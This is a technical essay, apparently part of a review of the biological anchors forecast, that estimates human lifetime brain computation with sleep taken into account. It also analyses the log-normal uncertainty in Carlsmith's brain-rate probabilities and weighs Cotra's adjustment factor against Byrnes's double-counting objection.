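People spend about 12 of their first 31.7 years asleep, and Cotra's figure of a billion seconds includes that time. Whether to subtract it depends on what is being counted. Sleep belongs in a count of computation, at whatever rate the sleeping brain runs, but not in a count of new experience, because a sleeper takes in almost nothing new. It is harder to decide whether sleep belongs in a count of training steps, because the sleeping brain may be going over old experience.

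Machine learning researchers routinely distinguish data from training steps. A data point is one example, and a training step is one round of adjusting the model. Training a model on the same text four times takes four times as many steps, and four times as much compute, as training on it once.

In a 2026 online discussion of why people learn from so little data, Byrnes gave the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that trained on 40 million games against itself. He imagined a version that needed an outside simulator for only 100 of those games, to learn the rules, and played the rest "in its head". He would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games important for understanding how the program learned. By the same reasoning, activity in a sleeping brain could be part of learning even though it brings in no new data.

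### Waking seconds by age

The earlier figure of 6.7 × 10^8 waking seconds assumes 16 waking hours a day at every age, but children sleep more than eight hours a day. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, estimated that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four. That is 5.8 × 10^7 seconds, or 46 percent of the four years, which is about 11 hours a day. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) assumes slightly more, 12 waking hours a day up to age three.

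The post that started the discussion with Byrnes extends LeCun's figure to age 12. Tripling it would give 1.73 × 10^8 waking seconds, which the post rounds up to 2 × 10^8 because older children sleep less. The rounded figure implies about 13.5 waking hours a day between ages 4 and 12.

The table below uses these two estimates up to age 12, then assumes 15 waking hours a day until age 18 and 16 after that. The last column shows the brain's total computation at 10^15 FLOP/s, excluding sleep.

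| Age | Calendar seconds | Waking seconds | Share awake | Waking-only total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 5.8 × 10^7 | 46% | 5.8 × 10^22 |
| 12 | 3.8 × 10^8 | 2.0 × 10^8 | 53% | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| 18 | 5.7 × 10^8 | 3.2 × 10^8 | 56% | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| 31.7 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 6.1 × 10^8 | 61% | 6.1 × 10^23 |

Allowing for children's extra sleep lowers the total waking time by age 31.7 from 6.7 × 10^8 to 6.1 × 10^8 seconds, about 9 percent. The hours assumed for teenagers and adults also have a small effect, since one more waking hour every day from age 12 on would add only 4 percent.

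### How active the brain is during sleep

A count of the brain's computation should include sleep, because the sleeping brain does a great deal. Sleep alternates between two main states: REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, when people have many of their most vivid dreams, and non-REM sleep, which ranges from light sleep to deep, or slow-wave, sleep. Non-REM sleep makes up about 75 percent of sleep time and REM sleep the other 25 percent, according to *Sleep neuroimaging* (Pereira, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

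PET scans can measure the brain's glucose use during a single stage of sleep, because researchers can inject the radioactive glucose substitute while the person sleeps and scan them after they wake. The image averages glucose use over the uptake period, so the person has to stay in that stage long enough.

*Cerebral Glucose Utilization During Sleep-Wake Cycle in Man* (Maquet, Dive and colleagues, 1990) measured brain glucose use in 11 young volunteers, but obtained only four usable scans of deep sleep and four of REM sleep. Glucose use was 44 percent lower in deep sleep than in waking. In REM sleep it was 4 percent higher, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Nine other people were scanned twice while awake, and each person's two readings differed by about 8 percent on average, so the fall in deep sleep is much larger than the usual variation between scans.

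In a larger study, *Regional cerebral glucose metabolic rate in human sleep*, Buchsbaum, Gillin and colleagues (1989) scanned 36 volunteers and found a smaller fall in glucose use, about 23 percent in non-REM sleep. Their sleepers were mostly in stages 2 and 3, while Maquet's were in stages 3 and 4, the deepest on the scale then in use. That probably explains part of the difference, since glucose use keeps falling as sleep deepens. Across the PET studies that Chen and Zhang (2021) review in *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness*, glucose use falls by 12 to 44 percent in non-REM sleep and oxygen use by 25 to 40 percent.

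These figures give a sleeping rate to put into the total. If s is the average rate during sleep as a fraction of the waking rate, then

brain total = 10^15 FLOP/s × (waking seconds + s × sleeping seconds).

With a 23 percent fall in non-REM sleep and no change in REM sleep, s = 0.75 × 0.77 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.83. A person aged 31.7 has slept for about 3.9 × 10^8 seconds, so the total is

10^15 × (6.1 × 10^8 + 0.83 × 3.9 × 10^8) ≈ 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

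Here 10^15 FLOP/s is the waking rate, which fits Carlsmith's estimate because people do tasks while awake.

The fall in glucose use during sleep may understate the fall in the brain's signalling, because cell upkeep continues all night. If upkeep takes 40 percent of the waking brain's energy and doesn't change during sleep, a 23 percent fall in total energy use means that the energy used for everything else falls by 38 percent. A 44 percent fall in the total means that it falls by 73 percent. The table shows how these assumptions affect the lifetime total.

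| Fall in rate during non-REM sleep | Average sleeping rate (waking = 1) | Brain total to 31.7, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, the smallest PET figure | 0.91 | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| 23%, from Buchsbaum and colleagues | 0.83 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
| 44%, deep sleep in Maquet and colleagues | 0.67 | 8.7 × 10^23 |
| 73%, the same after removing upkeep | 0.45 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| No computation in any sleep | 0 | 6.1 × 10^23 |

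The 44 and 73 percent rows deduct too much because they treat all non-REM sleep as deep sleep. The patients in Whitmarsh, Nguyen-Michel and colleagues (2026), *Sleep increases firing rate modulation during interictal epileptiform discharges*, spent only about a fifth of the night in deep sleep, which the paper describes as normal. A deduction of 5 to 15 percent therefore seems reasonable.

### Firing rates across the stages of sleep

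Most recordings of spikes during sleep come from animals. In mice, *Structure of cortical network activity across natural wake and sleep states* (Ohyama, Kanda and colleagues, 2020) found no statistically significant difference in firing rates between wakefulness and non-REM sleep for either of two types of neuron. Excitatory neurons, which push other cells towards firing, averaged 2.2 spikes per second awake and 2.0 asleep. Inhibitory neurons, which hold other cells back, averaged 4.9 awake and 3.9 asleep.

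The pattern of firing changed more than the average rate did. In non-REM sleep, groups of neurons in the mouse cortex switch together between active and nearly silent periods, and during the active periods they fire about as fast as they do in waking. Individual cells also fire more of their spikes in quick bursts, which makes the timing more predictable. Ohyama and colleagues measured the entropy of the spike trains, which is the number of bits needed to describe them. It fell 16 percent, from 17.8 bits per second in waking to 14.9 in non-REM sleep. A sleeping neuron's spikes could carry slightly less information even if their number stayed the same.

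Other studies find a clearer fall in firing. *The myth of the metabolic baseline*, a 2026 review, puts the fall at about 40 percent in non-REM sleep, close to the 38 percent obtained above by removing upkeep from Buchsbaum's figure. *Global sleep homeostasis reflects temporally and spatially integrated local cortical neuronal activity* reports that animals' neurons fired faster in waking than in non-REM sleep at every recording site, usually with an intermediate rate in REM sleep. *Sequential Neural Activity in Primary Motor Cortex during Sleep* reports that most of the recorded neurons in monkeys' motor cortex also fired less in slow-wave sleep.

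REM sleep affects brain regions differently. In *Neuronal firing rates diverge during REM and homogenize during non-REM*, Miyawaki, Watson and Diba (2019) analysed recordings from rats, sorting the main excitatory cells of each region into five groups by firing rate. As the rats passed from non-REM into REM sleep, average firing in the frontal cortex rose by 25 to 54 percent, depending on the group. In the hippocampus, the slowest group fired 42 percent less and only the fastest group fired more. PET scans of the whole brain would largely average out such differences.

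The best human evidence comes from Whitmarsh's eight patients, who had electrodes in and around the hippocampus because of severe epilepsy. The team recorded 112 single neurons and 131 small clusters. Between epileptic discharges, firing was highest before sleep, lower in REM sleep, and fell further with each deeper stage of non-REM sleep. Whitmarsh and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of 23 neurons disagreed. Their sample is larger, but it covers only one part of the brain in people taking medication for epilepsy.

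None of the firing-rate studies cited here suggests that the brain nearly shuts down during sleep. If firing falls by 40 percent in non-REM sleep and stays at the waking rate in REM sleep, the average sleeping rate is 0.7 of the waking rate, and the total to age 31.7 is 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Replay

Some of this activity repeats patterns from the day. As a rat runs along a track, neurons in its hippocampus called place cells fire one after another, each at a particular spot on the track. During non-REM sleep afterwards, many of the same cells fire again in the same order, in bursts lasting about a tenth of a second. Neuroscientists call this replay, and many think it helps to stabilize memories.

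Replay can be much faster than the original experience. Albert Lee and Matthew Wilson reported in 2002 that sequences in the rat hippocampus ran about 20 times faster in slow-wave sleep than they had on the track. David Euston and colleagues found in 2007 that replay in the rat prefrontal cortex was six to seven times faster than the original experience. During REM sleep, hippocampal replay in rats seems to run at roughly the original speed.

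Direct evidence from people is much scarcer. In 2022 Daniel Rubin and colleagues described one man with paralysis who had electrodes in his motor cortex. He played a memory game during the day, and the firing patterns from the game reappeared while he slept.

If replay runs at 20 times the original speed and takes up 5 percent of sleep, an hour of sleep could cover an hour of old experience. This would require a 120-millisecond burst every 2.4 seconds. Eight hours of sleep would then add the training steps of a second pass through half of a 16-hour day. This estimate is rough because the speed comes from rats and the 5 percent is an assumption, so the true number of extra passes in people could easily be several times higher or lower.

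Replay during sleep adds no computation beyond what the sleeping rate already covers, however many passes there are. A fast burst packs more spikes into a short time, but those spikes are already included in the brain's average firing rate and glucose use. Multiplying the sleeping brain's FLOP by 20 to allow for the speed of replay would count the same activity many times.

AI developers use methods that resemble replay. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, does better than people on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, partly because it re-analyses old experience as its model of the game improves. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. During training it practised only in its own simulation of the game. Both programs need less data because they do more computation for each hour of experience.

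Byrnes objects to using such tricks to explain why people learn from less data than machines do. A person who replays a memory while awake is mostly not paying attention to anything else, so replay replaces new sensory data and doesn't add to the total. This argument is good for daydreaming but weaker for sleep, when there is hardly any sensory data to replace. A night's replay could give the brain extra training steps without displacing new experience, although those steps still take up some of the calendar seconds that Cotra counts.

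Sleep may also change the brain's connections in ways that don't depend on repeating particular experiences. Miyawaki and colleagues found that sleep as a whole left rats' neurons firing more slowly, probably because it weakens synapses that grew stronger while the rats were awake. If that adjustment is necessary for learning, a machine that learned the same way would need computation for it too.

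### Comparing brains with machines

For the lifetime anchor, sleep should count at the brain's lower rate of computation during sleep. An AI model's training compute includes every pass over the data, even those that bring in nothing new. The equivalent for a brain is all the computation it does while growing up, unless computation during sleep contributes nothing to learning. If sleep is counted at the lower rate, Cotra's use of calendar seconds overstates the total by only about 5 to 15 percent.

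Excluding sleep lowers the total by a factor of 1.6 at age 31.7 and 1.8 at age 18. The factor exceeds two only if the count stops in early childhood, and is 2.2 at age four. Children's brains use more energy than adults' brains, and accounting for this roughly cancels the reduction. With the glucose-based rates for childhood, waking hours alone give 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP by age 31.7, not far below the standard 10^24.

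Comparisons of data should instead count only waking seconds, but some count all of them. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* multiplies the output of the eye's light-sensitive cells by 946 million seconds (30 calendar years) to get 153 petabytes of visual data (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). A later comment on the same page deducts 30 percent for sleep and uses the much lower capacity of the optic nerve, reducing the figure to about 0.8 petabytes. Sleep accounts for a factor of only 1.4 in that correction, and the lower data rate for about 130.

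LeCun's comparison handles sleep correctly but has the same difficulty with the data rate. His 2024 slides allow ten bytes a second for each of two million optic nerve fibres:

2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bytes/s × 5.8 × 10^7 s ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes by age four.

He compared this with about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text for a large language model. A more recent version of the argument, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, estimates that the child receives only about 10^14 bytes, or less than one byte per fibre per second over the same 16,000 hours. The post that Byrnes was answering uses measurements from guinea pig eyes and allows for the overlap between what the two eyes see. Its rate is about one-thirteenth of the one in LeCun's slides.

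Even a correct count of bytes may be a poor measure of learning. Byrnes thinks more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people blind from birth are as intelligent and competent as others, except at tasks that depend on sight. Blind and sighted children are awake for similar amounts of time but receive very different amounts of sensory data, so waking time seems the better measure of experience.

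The worst errors come from mixing the two ways of counting in one calculation. Suppose someone wants to know how much computation a brain does for each second of experience, to compare it with a model's compute per word. Using all the computation and only the waking seconds gives

9.3 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 6.1 × 10^8 s ≈ 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second of experience.

Excluding sleep from the computation but counting it as experience gives 6.1 × 10^23 ÷ 10^9, or 6.1 × 10^14. This is too low by a factor of 2.5, a larger error than either treatment of sleep would cause in the brain total at that age.

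## The uncertainty range of the brain's total

The choice of stopping age, children's more active brains and sleep each change the brain total by a factor of about two at most, while Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation rate covers a factor of 10,000. Combining the two uncertainties by multiplying the lowest values together, and then the highest, usually gives too wide a range, because the total reaches either end only if both factors are extreme in the same direction.

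### How uncertainties combine in a product

Logarithms make the problem easier. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and the logarithm of 10^15 is 15. Multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms, so

log(brain total) = log(brain rate) + log(development time).

In the standard calculation, this is 15 + 9 = 24.

The standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically lies from its average, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Two quantities are independent if learning one would tell you nothing about the other. The variance of the sum of two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so

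variance of log(brain total) = variance of log(brain rate) + variance of log(development time).

Because the rule adds squares, the larger uncertainty dominates. Standard deviations of 1 and 10 combine to give only 10.05.

A bell curve, or normal distribution, is symmetrical about its middle and has 90 percent of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of it. A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such a quantity is as likely to be more than ten times its middle value as less than a tenth of it, so the distribution suits quantities that researchers know only to within factors of ten. A log-normal quantity also can't be negative, whereas an ordinary bell curve centred on 10^15 FLOP/s and wide enough to reach 10^17 would put nearly half its probability below zero.

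Log-normal distributions also arise when many independent factors are multiplied, because the logarithm of the product is a sum of many independent quantities, and such sums tend towards a bell curve.

### A worked example

The following calculation uses assumed inputs for illustration. It treats 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s as a 90 percent range for the brain's rate of computation, although Carlsmith doesn't assign that probability to it. For development time, the 90 percent range is 3.2 × 10^8 seconds (the waking time up to age 18) to 10^9 seconds (all the time up to age 31.7). The calculation assumes that both factors are log-normal and independent.

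The logarithm of the brain rate runs from 13 to 17, or 2 on either side of 15, so its standard deviation is 2 ÷ 1.645 = 1.22. The logarithm of development time runs from about 8.5 to 9, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15.

| | Brain rate | Development time | Brain total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10^15 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^8 s | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 90 percent range | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10^8 to 10^9 s | 5.5 × 10^21 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
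| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 1.22 | 0.15 | 1.23 |
| Variance of the logarithm | 1.48 | 0.023 | 1.50 |

The median is near 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the 90 percent range is roughly 10^22 to 10^26. The standard figure of 10^24 has a 58 percent chance of being right to within a factor of ten.

Development time accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the variance. Settling the age and sleep questions completely would reduce the ratio between the ends of the 90 percent range from about 10,700 to 10,000, while measuring the brain rate exactly would reduce it to about three. Cotra multiplies a distribution of brain rates by a fixed development time of one billion seconds. This simplification has almost no effect on the width of her range, though it puts the median a little higher than in this example.

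### Whether the two factors are independent

The time and the rate probably aren't quite independent. A count of only waking seconds should use the brain's waking rate, while a count of every second should use a slightly lower average that includes sleep, so a shorter time goes with a higher rate. The choice of goal can instead link a longer time to a higher rate, because a machine that has to match a leading scientist may need both a longer education and more of what the brain can do than one that has to match a competent clerk.

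Correlation measures this kind of link on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for independent quantities. If r is the correlation between the two logarithms, the variance of their sum gains an extra term:

2 × r × (standard deviation of log rate) × (standard deviation of log time).

The correlation r between development time and the brain rate has little effect on the range, even at its extremes, because the uncertainty in development time is relatively small. With r = 1, the 90 percent range is 3.2 × 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, exactly the range given by multiplying the two lowest values together and the two highest values together. With r = −1, it is 10^22 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

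### Why an average misleads

The median is the value that the true total is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The two are equal for a bell curve, but the mean of a log-normal distribution is higher than its median because a few very large values raise the average. For example, if the brain's rate were equally likely to be 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s, the mean would be about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 50 times the logarithmic midpoint of 10^15.

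For a log-normal whose base-10 logarithm has variance v,

mean = median × 10^(1.15 × v).

With v = 1.50, the mean is about 53 times the median, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The true total has only about an 8 percent chance of exceeding the mean, so an "average" or "expected" brain total taken from this distribution is probably far too high.

Averaging published estimates causes the same problem. AI Impacts lists three emulation estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom: 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Their ordinary average is 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the largest estimate, and it hardly depends on the two smaller ones. Averaging the logarithms gives 4.6 × 10^21. Neither average means much here, because the three estimates describe simulations at different levels of detail.

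The median is the better summary of how much computation a brain probably does. The mean is useful for calculating the expected bill if someone had to pay a fixed price per FLOP, whatever the total turned out to be.

### Stated probabilities for the brain rate

Carlsmith gives only two probabilities on his main question. He thinks it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He doesn't give a finer breakdown because it would depend on how efficient the best possible program could be, which he didn't investigate.

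An appendix to his report gives finer probabilities for a narrower quantity, the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a model that performs the brain's tasks and has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. These units and connections must play roughly the same part in the model's performance as their counterparts do in the brain. The units can have internal structure, and the model can contain other components, but those components can't perform the tasks by themselves in some highly efficient way. He also assumes that the hardware does no computation on zeros.

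The last column of the table multiplies the ends of each range by the median development time from the worked example.

| Brain rate, FLOP/s | Probability in the appendix | Probability in the worked example | Brain total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | 5% | Below 6 × 10^21 |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 45% | 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^23 |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | 45% | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^25 |
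| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | 5% | 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^29 |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | Less than 0.0001% | Above 6 × 10^29 |

Carlsmith puts 60 percent of his probability between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, so calling that a 90 percent range overstates his confidence.

A rate below 10^13 would require every part of the estimate to be small. Neurons might fire less than 0.1 times a second on average, or one operation might cover several spikes if only a cell's firing rate matters. Learning would also have to take less than one FLOP per arriving spike. He thinks many experts, including some who favour simple models, would consider this range too low. He still gives it a 15 percent probability, partly because there may be simplifications nobody has thought of yet.

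He sees little positive evidence for rates between 10^17 and 10^21. He still gives them 20 percent because researchers have needed large networks to imitate single neurons, synapses may need updating at every time step, and he may have made a mistake he hasn't noticed. The range also covers four orders of magnitude, twice as many as either of the two below it. The last 5 percent, for rates above 10^21, allows for the chance that the experts who rule them out are wrong, perhaps because the brain relies on continuous chemical processes that are easy for cells but very hard to reproduce with arithmetic.

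These figures give a 45 percent chance that 10^15 is enough, slightly less than "more likely than not". The two statements are compatible because the appendix excludes many programs that the main question allows, including any that replace a group of neurons with a simpler summary.

The same restriction explains why the appendix gives the high end more probability than the low end. In a shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith finds the case that less than 10^13 to 10^17 could be enough more compelling than the case that more is needed. One of his reasons is that evolution couldn't redesign the brain from scratch and had to fit it within limits on volume, energy and genome size, so an engineer might do better. A model that must keep every neuron and synapse can't fully use such improvements.

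### What the wider tails do to the total

Under the appendix probabilities, the upper end of a 90 percent range for the brain rate is 10^21 FLOP/s, so the upper end for the brain total is about 6 × 10^29 FLOP. The lower end depends on how far the bottom 15 percent of the probability extends below 10^13 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith doesn't specify. If that 15 percent is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP/s, the lower end of the total is about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The 90 percent range then covers about nine orders of magnitude instead of four.

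The median moves much less. If the probability within each row of the table is also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median total is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the standard figure. But the chance that the true total is within a factor of ten of 10^24 falls from 58 percent to about 30 percent.

The mean is not useful here. The 5 percent chance of a rate above 10^21 FLOP/s is enough alone to raise the mean rate to at least 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s and the mean total to at least 3 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 20,000 times the median. Almost all of that mean comes from a possibility that Carlsmith includes mainly in case his other reasoning is wrong.

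Most of this extra width can't come from uncertainty about synapse counts and firing rates. The three factors in his estimate for transmission have ranges of one, one and two orders of magnitude. If each were a 90 percent range and the three were independent, adding their variances on a log scale would give a combined range of only about 2.4 orders of magnitude, from 6 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The limit on the brain's energy would narrow it further. The appendix's wider range must come mostly from doubt about whether the budget counts the right things.

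### Degrees of belief and shared errors

Carlsmith describes his probabilities as subjective levels of confidence. He trained in philosophy and formed his view by reading and consulting more than 30 experts, most of them in neuroscience. His probabilities were still shifting somewhat in the final stages of the project as he came across new evidence.

He warns that his experts weren't a representative sample. He found them partly through professional connections and recommendations from other interviewees, and they had to be willing to discuss the question. He thinks this selection may have favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. If so, the upper tail should be heavier than he makes it.

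Thirty experts also provide less evidence than thirty independent measurements would, because they learned from much of the same literature. Suppose each expert's estimate has an error with variance V, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of c. The average of n estimates then has an error with variance

V × (c + (1 − c) ÷ n).

With 30 independent experts, this is V ÷ 30. If we assume c = 0.5 instead, it is 0.52 × V, about what two independent experts would give. Consulting hundreds more experts would barely reduce it, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

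The assumption that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives could be an error of this kind, and better measurements of firing rates would not reveal it. Assumptions about the right level of detail can also have very large effects. In AI Impacts' list, the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough ordinary computing power is 2042 for Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest emulation estimate and 2087 for their highest. A researcher who took one level of detail for granted could report a narrow range that leaves out the estimates at other levels.

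Some of the uncertainty is about what the brain's FLOP/s means. Carlsmith began the project expecting to find an accepted meaning and came to doubt that there was one. He considered several definitions, such as the least computation any program would need, the least that a program resembling the brain would need, and the amount that the first human-built system will actually use. Each could give a different number, and none fully satisfied him. A distribution for the brain's total can express uncertainty about the answer under one definition, but it can't determine which definition a forecast of training compute should use.

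## From the brain's total to a training requirement for transformative AI

In her 2020 draft, Cotra multiplied the brain total by an adjustment factor because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than people. An early version of her model set this factor at 1, but she came to think a larger factor was much more likely. She gave it a probability distribution with a median of about 1,000, which moves the central estimate of the training requirement from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

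Cotra's distribution is log-normal, with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude and a longer tail above the median than below it. She thought there was about an even chance that 1,000 times the brain total would be enough. If it wasn't, she had little idea how much more it would take. These estimates assume that a human lifetime is the right guide.

### Why the factor is about 1,000

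One of Cotra's four reasons for a factor well above 1 is that the models of 2020 needed far more experience than a person gets. Besides GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of reading, she counts 10,000 subjective lifetimes of play for AlphaStar and 200 for OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. None of these models came close to transforming the economy, and she didn't expect larger ones to need much less data.

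A model can train on a lot of data without using a lot of computation. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast. That is a tenth of the brain total. Spread over 100 lifetimes of reading, it comes to about 10^12 FLOP per second of experience, a thousandth of the brain's rate, which is why GPT-3 could use so much data. The data argument therefore raises the requirement above 10^24 only if a transformative model has to be much larger than GPT-3.

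Cotra thought it would have to be. Her central guess for running such a model is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain rate, and she argues that size affects training compute twice. A larger model needs more computation for each second of experience, and it also has more parameters, so it needs more experience. Elsewhere in the report she assumes that the amount of data grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. A model ten times as large would then take

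10 × 10^0.8 ≈ 63

times as much computation to train, which she rounds to 100.

A simple calculation, not one of Cotra's, shows how data and size together could lead to her median. If a model runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and trains for 100 lifetimes, as GPT-3 did, it needs

10^16 × 10^11 = 10^27 FLOP.

This leaves out the extra data that such a large model would need. Cotra's neural network anchors include it and give much higher figures. With about 10^13 data points of one subjective second each, the same model would need 10^29 FLOP, and longer tasks would require more.

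She saw two ways the lifetime anchor could still be right, though she thought both unlikely. A transformative model might run on only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second and learn from tasks lasting 1 to 10 seconds. Alternatively, researchers might find a way to train a brain-sized model on far less data than the trends suggest.

Her next reason comes from a brief comparison of human technology with nature by Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He found that artefacts tend to need 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra compares the brain rate to the energy needed to run something, and the brain total to the energy needed to make it. On that analogy, 1,000 is at the low end of the range for the brain total.

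Finally, evolution may give babies useful knowledge from the start, such as an intuitive grasp of what faces look like, how languages are structured and how objects move. The brain total leaves out the computation needed to acquire this knowledge. A machine might need extra computation to catch up, or researchers might need several attempts to build the knowledge in. This is the weakest argument for a factor of 1,000, since even a whole extra lifetime of catching up would only double the total.

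The reasons also overlap. The data argument and the size argument both concern how much experience a model needs, so multiplying a separate factor for each would count some of the same data twice. Cotra chose a median of 1,000 because it seemed reasonable in light of all four reasons, rather than calculating it from them, and she called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Byrnes's double-counting objection

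Byrnes argues that part of the adjustment counts the inefficiency of machines twice. Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into FLOP, so his 10^15 FLOP/s should include any efficiency lost by doing a brain's work on a computer.

Byrnes illustrates this with electricity. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s draws 200 kilowatts. The brain draws about 20 watts, so the computer is already 10,000 times less efficient. Adding a further factor of 1,000 because human technology is generally less efficient than nature would give 200 megawatts, which is clearly wrong because the 200-kilowatt figure already reflects the efficiency of real hardware. Newer chips make the gap much smaller, but the argument doesn't depend on its size.

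Byrnes's best guess is a factor well below 1, once engineers have had a few years to make the software efficient. He argues, as he does for his low estimate of the brain's computation rate, that programmers could code the brain's methods directly. For example, one line of code that computes a sine wave could replace a loop of 30 neurons that produces a repeating rhythm. He adds that silicon chips are perhaps ten million times faster than brains, though less parallel, so they can use step-by-step methods that would be far too slow for neurons.

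His argument assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, that people can understand it, and that somebody will eventually discover it. He says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions, but if they hold, he gives a probability of more than 25 percent that training a transformative model would cost less than $10 million.

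The objection most weakens the comparison with artefacts. Energy wasted by hardware doesn't belong in a FLOP count, so Christiano's figures can't justify a larger count if they only reflect poor hardware. But Carlsmith assumes the right software in his estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, so the estimate can't already include the extra computation that worse software would need. Cotra's comparison makes sense if it represents how far human-designed learning algorithms fall short of the brain's, but energy figures for physical objects are weak evidence about that.

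Her data argument doesn't double count, because Carlsmith's rate doesn't determine how many seconds of experience a machine needs. Byrnes instead rejects the argument because an algorithm that worked like the brain's would presumably need about as much data as a brain does. That is true on his assumptions, but it doesn't help anyone training today's neural networks.

The size argument is still partly valid. Larger networks do need more data, but Cotra's guess that a transformative model must be ten times as large as a brain rests partly on the same comparison with artefacts. Without that tenfold increase, training a model for 100 lifetimes at the brain's rate of computation would take 10^26 FLOP, an adjustment factor of 100. The argument from inborn knowledge still justifies a small addition on either view, because a brain-like program without a baby's inborn knowledge would have to make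 up for it in training.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about which algorithm a forecast should assume. Cotra's factor applies to the methods of 2020, and Byrnes's applies to a method nobody had found when he wrote. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander reports that as of 2026 AI has not shifted to a new paradigm and has improved largely through more computation, as Cotra expected. For existing AI, a factor above 1 is better supported than one below it.

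### How much the factor adds to the uncertainty

The adjustment factor is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the training requirement. The table combines the earlier example for the brain total with Cotra's 5 orders of magnitude, again treating the factors as independent.

| | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Variance | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
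| Brain rate | 1.22 | 1.48 | 5.6% |
| Adjustment factor | 5 | 25 | 94.3% |
| Training requirement | 5.15 | 26.5 | 100% |

For a log-normal with a median of 10^27 FLOP, the 90 percent range is about 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^35 FLOP, or 17 orders of magnitude, compared with about four for the brain total. Even perfect knowledge of the brain's rate and development time would narrow this range only to about 16.5 orders of magnitude. Better synapse counts or a settled answer about sleep would therefore improve the brain estimate but barely reduce the uncertainty in the training requirement.

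The lower end isn't believable, because at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, a transformative model would take less computation to train than ResNet-152, which only classifies images.

### Removing the low values

Cotra discarded the requirements that seemed too low. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million to train, and several companies could have afforded a far larger run. If that much computation, or a little more, were enough for a transformative model, she would expect some company to have trained one already, or at least to have earned a great deal from weaker versions.

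She set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and left the probabilities above 10^27 alone. Between the two, she kept a share that rises steadily on a logarithmic scale:

share kept = (log(requirement) − 23) ÷ 4.

A requirement of 10^26 FLOP keeps three-quarters of its original probability, 10^25 keeps half, and 10^24, the unadjusted brain total, keeps a quarter. She then scaled up the remaining probabilities so that they added up to one.

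This removed about 30 percent of the probability in the lifetime anchor. The anchor that assumes a neural network trained on short tasks lost about 10 percent, and the others lost less than 5 percent. Cotra treated the loss as evidence against the lifetime anchor, which was one reason she gave it a weight of only 5 percent. She describes the evidence as almost a factor of two, but a 30 percent loss reduces a hypothesis's weight by a factor of only about 1.4.

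The plain log-normal gives a similar loss, about 35 percent. About 22 percent of its probability lies below 10^23 FLOP, and all of that is lost. Another 28 percent lies between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, and the partial discount removes a little less than half of it, or 13 percent of the total probability. Cotra's distribution is skewed right and so has a thinner lower tail, which could explain the difference between the two losses.

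Cotra's published median of about 10^28 is harder to match, because the plain log-normal has a remaining median of about 2 × 10^29. A narrower spread fits better. If the 5 orders of magnitude are the distance from the median to either end of a 90 percent range, the standard deviation is about 3 orders of magnitude. The loss is then 28 percent and the remaining median is 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, both close to her figures. She may have used "standard deviation" loosely. The adjustment factor would still account for 86 percent of the variance.

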